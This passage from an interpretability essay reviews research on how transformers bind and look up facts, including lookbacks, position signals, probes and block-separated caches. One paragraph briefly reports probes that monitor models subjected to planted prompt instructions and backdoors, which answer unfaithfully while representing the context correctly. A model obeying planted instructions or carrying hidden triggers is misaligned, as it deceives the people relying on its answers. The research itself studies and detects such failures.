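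Feng and Steinhardt found the marks in every sufficiently large model of the two families they studied, but in one question-answering task the model used a different mechanism. The marks lie in a continuous space, and when two of them were close together, accuracy on two pairs fell to about 50%. A model can therefore confuse pairs whose marks are similar.

### Looking up an answer in two steps

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied how a model gets from marks like these to an answer. In their stories, two characters each fill a container without seeing what the other does, and the model has to say what one of them believes is in a container. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is about Carla's cup. A second story reverses the order of the characters and containers and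 uses new drinks, so the correct answer, tea, is the first drink in the text.

The experimenters copied the vector at the last token, where the model produces its answer, from the second run into the first. In Llama-3-70B, copying it after layer 56 changed the answer from coffee to tea, so by that point the vector contained the drink itself. Copying it at layers 34 to 52 changed the answer to beer, which was the answer in neither run. At those layers, the vector must have held something like "the first drink", which the model then looked up in the story it was reading. These results were consistent across 80 cases, all using stories that the model answered correctly without intervention.

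Prakash and colleagues call this a lookback. While reading, the model stores the content at the drink's token along with an address that includes marks for the character and the container. After the question, the model builds a matching pointer at the last token, which attention uses to find the address and fetch the drink. They suggest that models learn to do this because the question comes only after the text, so it helps to store each item in a way that lets it be found later.

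Copying only a few directions of the vector worked as well as copying all of it, so the pointer occupied a separable part of a vector that also held other information. The code did the same in the earlier example with two facts in two numbers.

### Twenty pairs instead of two

Experiments with two or three pairs say little about a long contract. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used lists of up to twenty and found that a model combines three ways of finding an answer. They separated these by swapping between contexts in which each way leads to a different answer:

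> Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?

> Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

They copied the last token's vector from the second run into the first, at a layer just before the model fetches its answer. If the vector meant "the second pair", the model would answer jam. If it meant "whatever goes with Ann", the model would answer ale. If it pointed to the entry for "pie", the model would answer pie. If the copy had no effect, the model would still answer tea.

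In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, position almost entirely determined the answer when the pair was the first or last of twenty, but it accounted for only about 20% of the answers in the middle of the list. There the model relied more on the other two ways of finding the item, and many of the remaining answers were items close to the indicated position. The pattern also appeared in larger models, up to 72 billion parameters.

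Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether the three signals were enough by fitting a small formula that adds them up and comparing its predictions with the model's own probabilities. On a scale where 1 means identical, the formula scored 0.95. Position alone scored 0.44, worse than predicting all twenty items equally often (0.50).

They also checked that the third signal was a pointer and not the answer. They changed the second context so that Ann loved cod, which the first context never mentions. Copying the vector at the same layer no longer produced the second context's answer, because the first context had no "cod" for the pointer to refer to. Copying it one layer later, after the model had retrieved the answer, produced "cod".

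When Gur-Arieh and colleagues added up to about 10,000 tokens of filler between the pairs, the position signal almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first pair. They suggest this could help explain why models lose track of facts in the middle of a long context.

Imprecise position information makes it hard for a model to find the ninth of twenty locker codes, but it doesn't show that the codes have merged. Most wrong answers were neighbouring items from the list. A model that blended its facts should sometimes produce an item that isn't on the list, such as a code with half its digits from each of two lockers. The scoring covered only items on the list, so it could not have detected such blends.

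The three signals also make the causal test harder. For an ordinary question, all three lead to the same item, so a model that loses one may still succeed with another. This is the Clouseau problem again, with several routes to one belief. Telling the signals apart required a context designed so that they led to different items.

A follow-up, *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026), tests whether the model ever gathers its facts into a single summary. It uses contexts in which objects move between boxes, and trains probes to read the boxes' contents from Llama-3.1-70B's activations. It reports that the final token does not encode the contents of all the boxes. This fits with the lookback result, because a model that can fetch each item when needed doesn't need to keep them all in one vector.

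### Decoding a fact and using it

Reading a fact from the activations is easier than showing that the model uses it, and some scores overstate how well a probe works. Suppose seven boxes each hold different objects, and a probe predicts whether a given object is in a given box. A probe that always predicts "not in this box" is right six times out of seven without using the activations at all.

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, built on the earlier binding work to extract whole statements from activations. After the model reads "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", their method probes individual tokens for the words' meanings and uses binding to join them into WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist). They trained the probes on simple template sentences and a fixed list of properties, but the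 probes also worked when the same facts appeared in short stories or in Spanish.

Feng and colleagues then looked at three situations in which models answer unfaithfully: instructions planted in the prompt, backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour) and gender bias. The decoded statements stayed faithful to the context even when the models' answers didn't. They conclude that models often represent the context correctly but fail to act on it.

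This result is mixed evidence for separate beliefs. It is good evidence that a statement has a recognisable form in the activations, but in those cases the statement about Greg's job had little influence on the answer. Ramsey and colleagues distinguished having a relevant belief from using it, and a decoder can only show that a model has one. A log of everything a model represents would include statements that had no effect on what it did.

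To look for the stored verdict on account roles, Li trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Two features each separated the two verdicts perfectly, yet setting the best one to its opposite value changed almost none of the decision. Doing the same to the top three features changed about 0.30 of the decision, and to the top thirty about 0.54.

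Another comparison on Llama-3.1-8B supports the same conclusion. Li changed the activations along a direction found by training a classifier to tell the verdicts apart, which recovered 0.02 of the decision. Changing them along the difference between the average activations for each verdict recovered 0.22 to 0.23, and changing them along a random direction recovered 0.01. Li tested only 12 cases per model, but the results are a good reason to test any claimed representation by changing it.

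### Facts processed in separate blocks

Swaps change facts after the model has read the whole context. Another approach keeps the facts from mixing as the model reads. An engineer can run prefill on each block of a text separately, correct the positions and join the caches, so that no token in one block has attended to a token in another. If the model needs facts to interact while it reads them, its answers should get worse.

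Processing independent facts in separate blocks did little harm. When Li divided a file about a user into as many as sixteen blocks, Qwen3-4B's decisions still matched those from the unsplit file. This agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems, because Li notes that smaller models tended to give a constant answer in a related test. In a test on long real conversations, with 1,540 questions per model, Li processed each conversation as one block, apart from the rest of the context, so its internal links stayed intact. Answer accuracy stayed within 1.5 percentage points of full recomputation for three Qwen3 models and within 2.7 points for Llama-3.1-8B.

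The results were different for linked facts. In a further test, one line of the file specified which setting governed a request, and another line gave that setting's value. For example, the first line might be "Refunds depend on the clearance level" and the second "The clearance level is low." The model needed both lines to choose an action. In one condition the block boundary fell between the two lines, and in the other it fell after both.

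With full recomputation, Llama-3.1-8B chose correctly in 85% of 80 cases. When both lines were in one block, its decision agreed with the fully recomputed one 76% of the time. When the boundary separated them, agreement fell to 46%, which is about what guessing would give if the model had two actions to choose from, as in Li's similar tests. Splitting an independent pair lowered agreement by only 0.04, but Li's appendix attributes that figure to Mistral-7B, so the comparison is between two models as well as two kinds of fact.

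Both lines were in the cache when the model made its decision, and it could attend to both, but it did not have the result of processing the second line with the first in view. Li concludes that the model normally connects the two lines during prefill and doesn't make up for a missing connection when the question arrives. The model answered directly in this test. If it had written out its reasoning, it could have looked up the definition and then the value, which might have recovered much of the loss.

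### Models built to keep blocks apart

A few systems process blocks separately by design, mainly to reuse cached text in new contexts. Block-Attention adapts an existing transformer so that blocks don't attend to one another, and KVLink is another system for reusing caches. *Memory as a Cache* (Wang and Liu, 2026) cites an independent evaluation of such methods, which found that they reduced quality by 7 to 18 points compared with ordinary prefill.

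Their own model, SMem, is trained from scratch and has separation built into its architecture. An encoder turns each block of 64 tokens into a set of memory vectors without access to any other block. A second component, the reader, writes the output and attends to the vectors of earlier blocks but never changes them. Deleting a block's vectors therefore leaves exactly the memory the model would have had if it had never read the block. Later blocks keep their position numbers. The separation holds whatever the weights are, because the architecture determines what can attend to what.

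Wang and Liu tested this by hiding a key and a value in ordinary web text. In all 40 conditions, deleting the block that contained them returned the model's accuracy to its level when nothing was hidden. Deleting a neighbouring block changed accuracy by less than 0.04.

Exact deletion doesn't always bring accuracy to zero. In another test, small models had to copy rare words from earlier in the text. Their accuracy was about 0.60, and it fell to about 0.36 after every block containing the evidence was deleted. Deletion removed 0.23 of the original accuracy, the vectors for the current block accounted for 0.18, and the weights and the current block's own tokens accounted for 0.19. The remaining 0.36 therefore did not come from a trace of the deleted blocks left in memory, though it could be mistaken for one.

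Wang and Liu trained pairs of small models that differed only in whether tokens could attend beyond their own block. The restricted models did a little worse overall, by 0.156 nats per token (a measure of how much probability the model gives the correct next token). As expected, the gap was much larger, 1.34 nats, on less common words that had already appeared in an earlier block. That corresponds to giving the right word about a quarter of the probability that the unrestricted models gave it.

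The reader can compensate by making the connections later. In a synthetic task where the answer required following a chain of $k$ lookups, a narrow reader needed $k$ rounds of attention. For example, finding which floor the parcel is on would take one round to get from the parcel to the blue locker and another to get from the locker to the floor. With several reader layers, SMem's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was between 4.7% better and 2.8% worse than a comparable transformer's. A transformer with rotary positions did 7.4% to 8.5% better than SMem. All these models are small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters.

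SMem's blocks are separate inside a neural network, so it is a counterexample to the claim that separate information can exist only in text. It doesn't show how finely a network can divide its information. Every token in a block can attend to every other, so a block with two sentences may blend them. Each sentence could be its own block, but then the division into facts would come from the text's punctuation. A critic can fairly say that SMem's memory is discrete because its designers gave it the text's boundaries.

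### Independent facts and the three tests

The swaps are fairly good evidence that the activations of ordinary transformers are functionally discrete for unrelated facts. Changing the activations for one country changed the answer about one person and left the answer about the other unchanged. The main weakness is that the cleanest results came from only two or three short sentences written from a template. In longer lists the model sometimes selected a neighbour of the right item, although this looks more like trouble finding facts than trouble storing them separately. These experiments also need access to a model's activations, so most used open models that are now old.

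There is also some evidence for semantic interpretability. Within one language model, binding marks transferred from fruit to countries, and probes trained on templates could read facts from Spanish text. These results don't show whether two different models store "Greg is a nurse" in recognisably similar ways. Feng and Steinhardt found the same strategy in two model families, which is weaker evidence than finding the same vectors would be.

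Swaps have their clearest advantage over deleting text in tests of causal role. When the model answered "beer", the experimenters knew which stored item it had fetched, because they had changed the pointer and nothing in the story. In the desk-note example, where two sentences both give 4471, an experimenter could copy in a vector that points to one sentence to test whether the model can use it. This would not show which sentence the model used in the original run.

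### Should linked beliefs come apart?

Whether common sense expects a person to be able to lose linked beliefs one at a time depends on the kind of link.

Some beliefs contain others, and Egan's point about Henry's phone applies to them. A model that loses the blue locker's code may also lose the beliefs that follow from it.

Other beliefs guide action only in combination. Suppose a man believes that the spare key is where his sister left it, and also that she left it under the mat. If he forgets about the mat, he can't find the key, but he still believes it is where she left it. We would ordinarily expect that he could lose either belief alone, and that losing either would stop him from finding the key. In Li's test with split blocks, the model had to choose an action that depended on two facts, so its failure doesn't show that it had lost either one. To find out, an experimenter would have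 to ask it separately which setting governs the request and what the setting's value is.

People also hold a conclusion as a separate belief once they have drawn it, so it is consistent with common sense that Li's model keeps acting on a conclusion after the stored reason for it has changed.

Losing the unit in Zhou and colleagues' duration records is harder to excuse. A person who reads "Duration = 18; use the earlier unit" normally understands at once that it means 18 hours, and we would expect them to remember this even if they later forgot the old duration. Qwen3-32B often lost the unit once the experimenters masked the old record, so it hadn't reliably made a separate copy of the unit.

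A model that resolved every such reference while reading would behave more like a person on this test. It would also store more of each sentence's content in the cache entries for later sentences, so an experimenter deleting a sentence from the cache would have more copies of its content to find.
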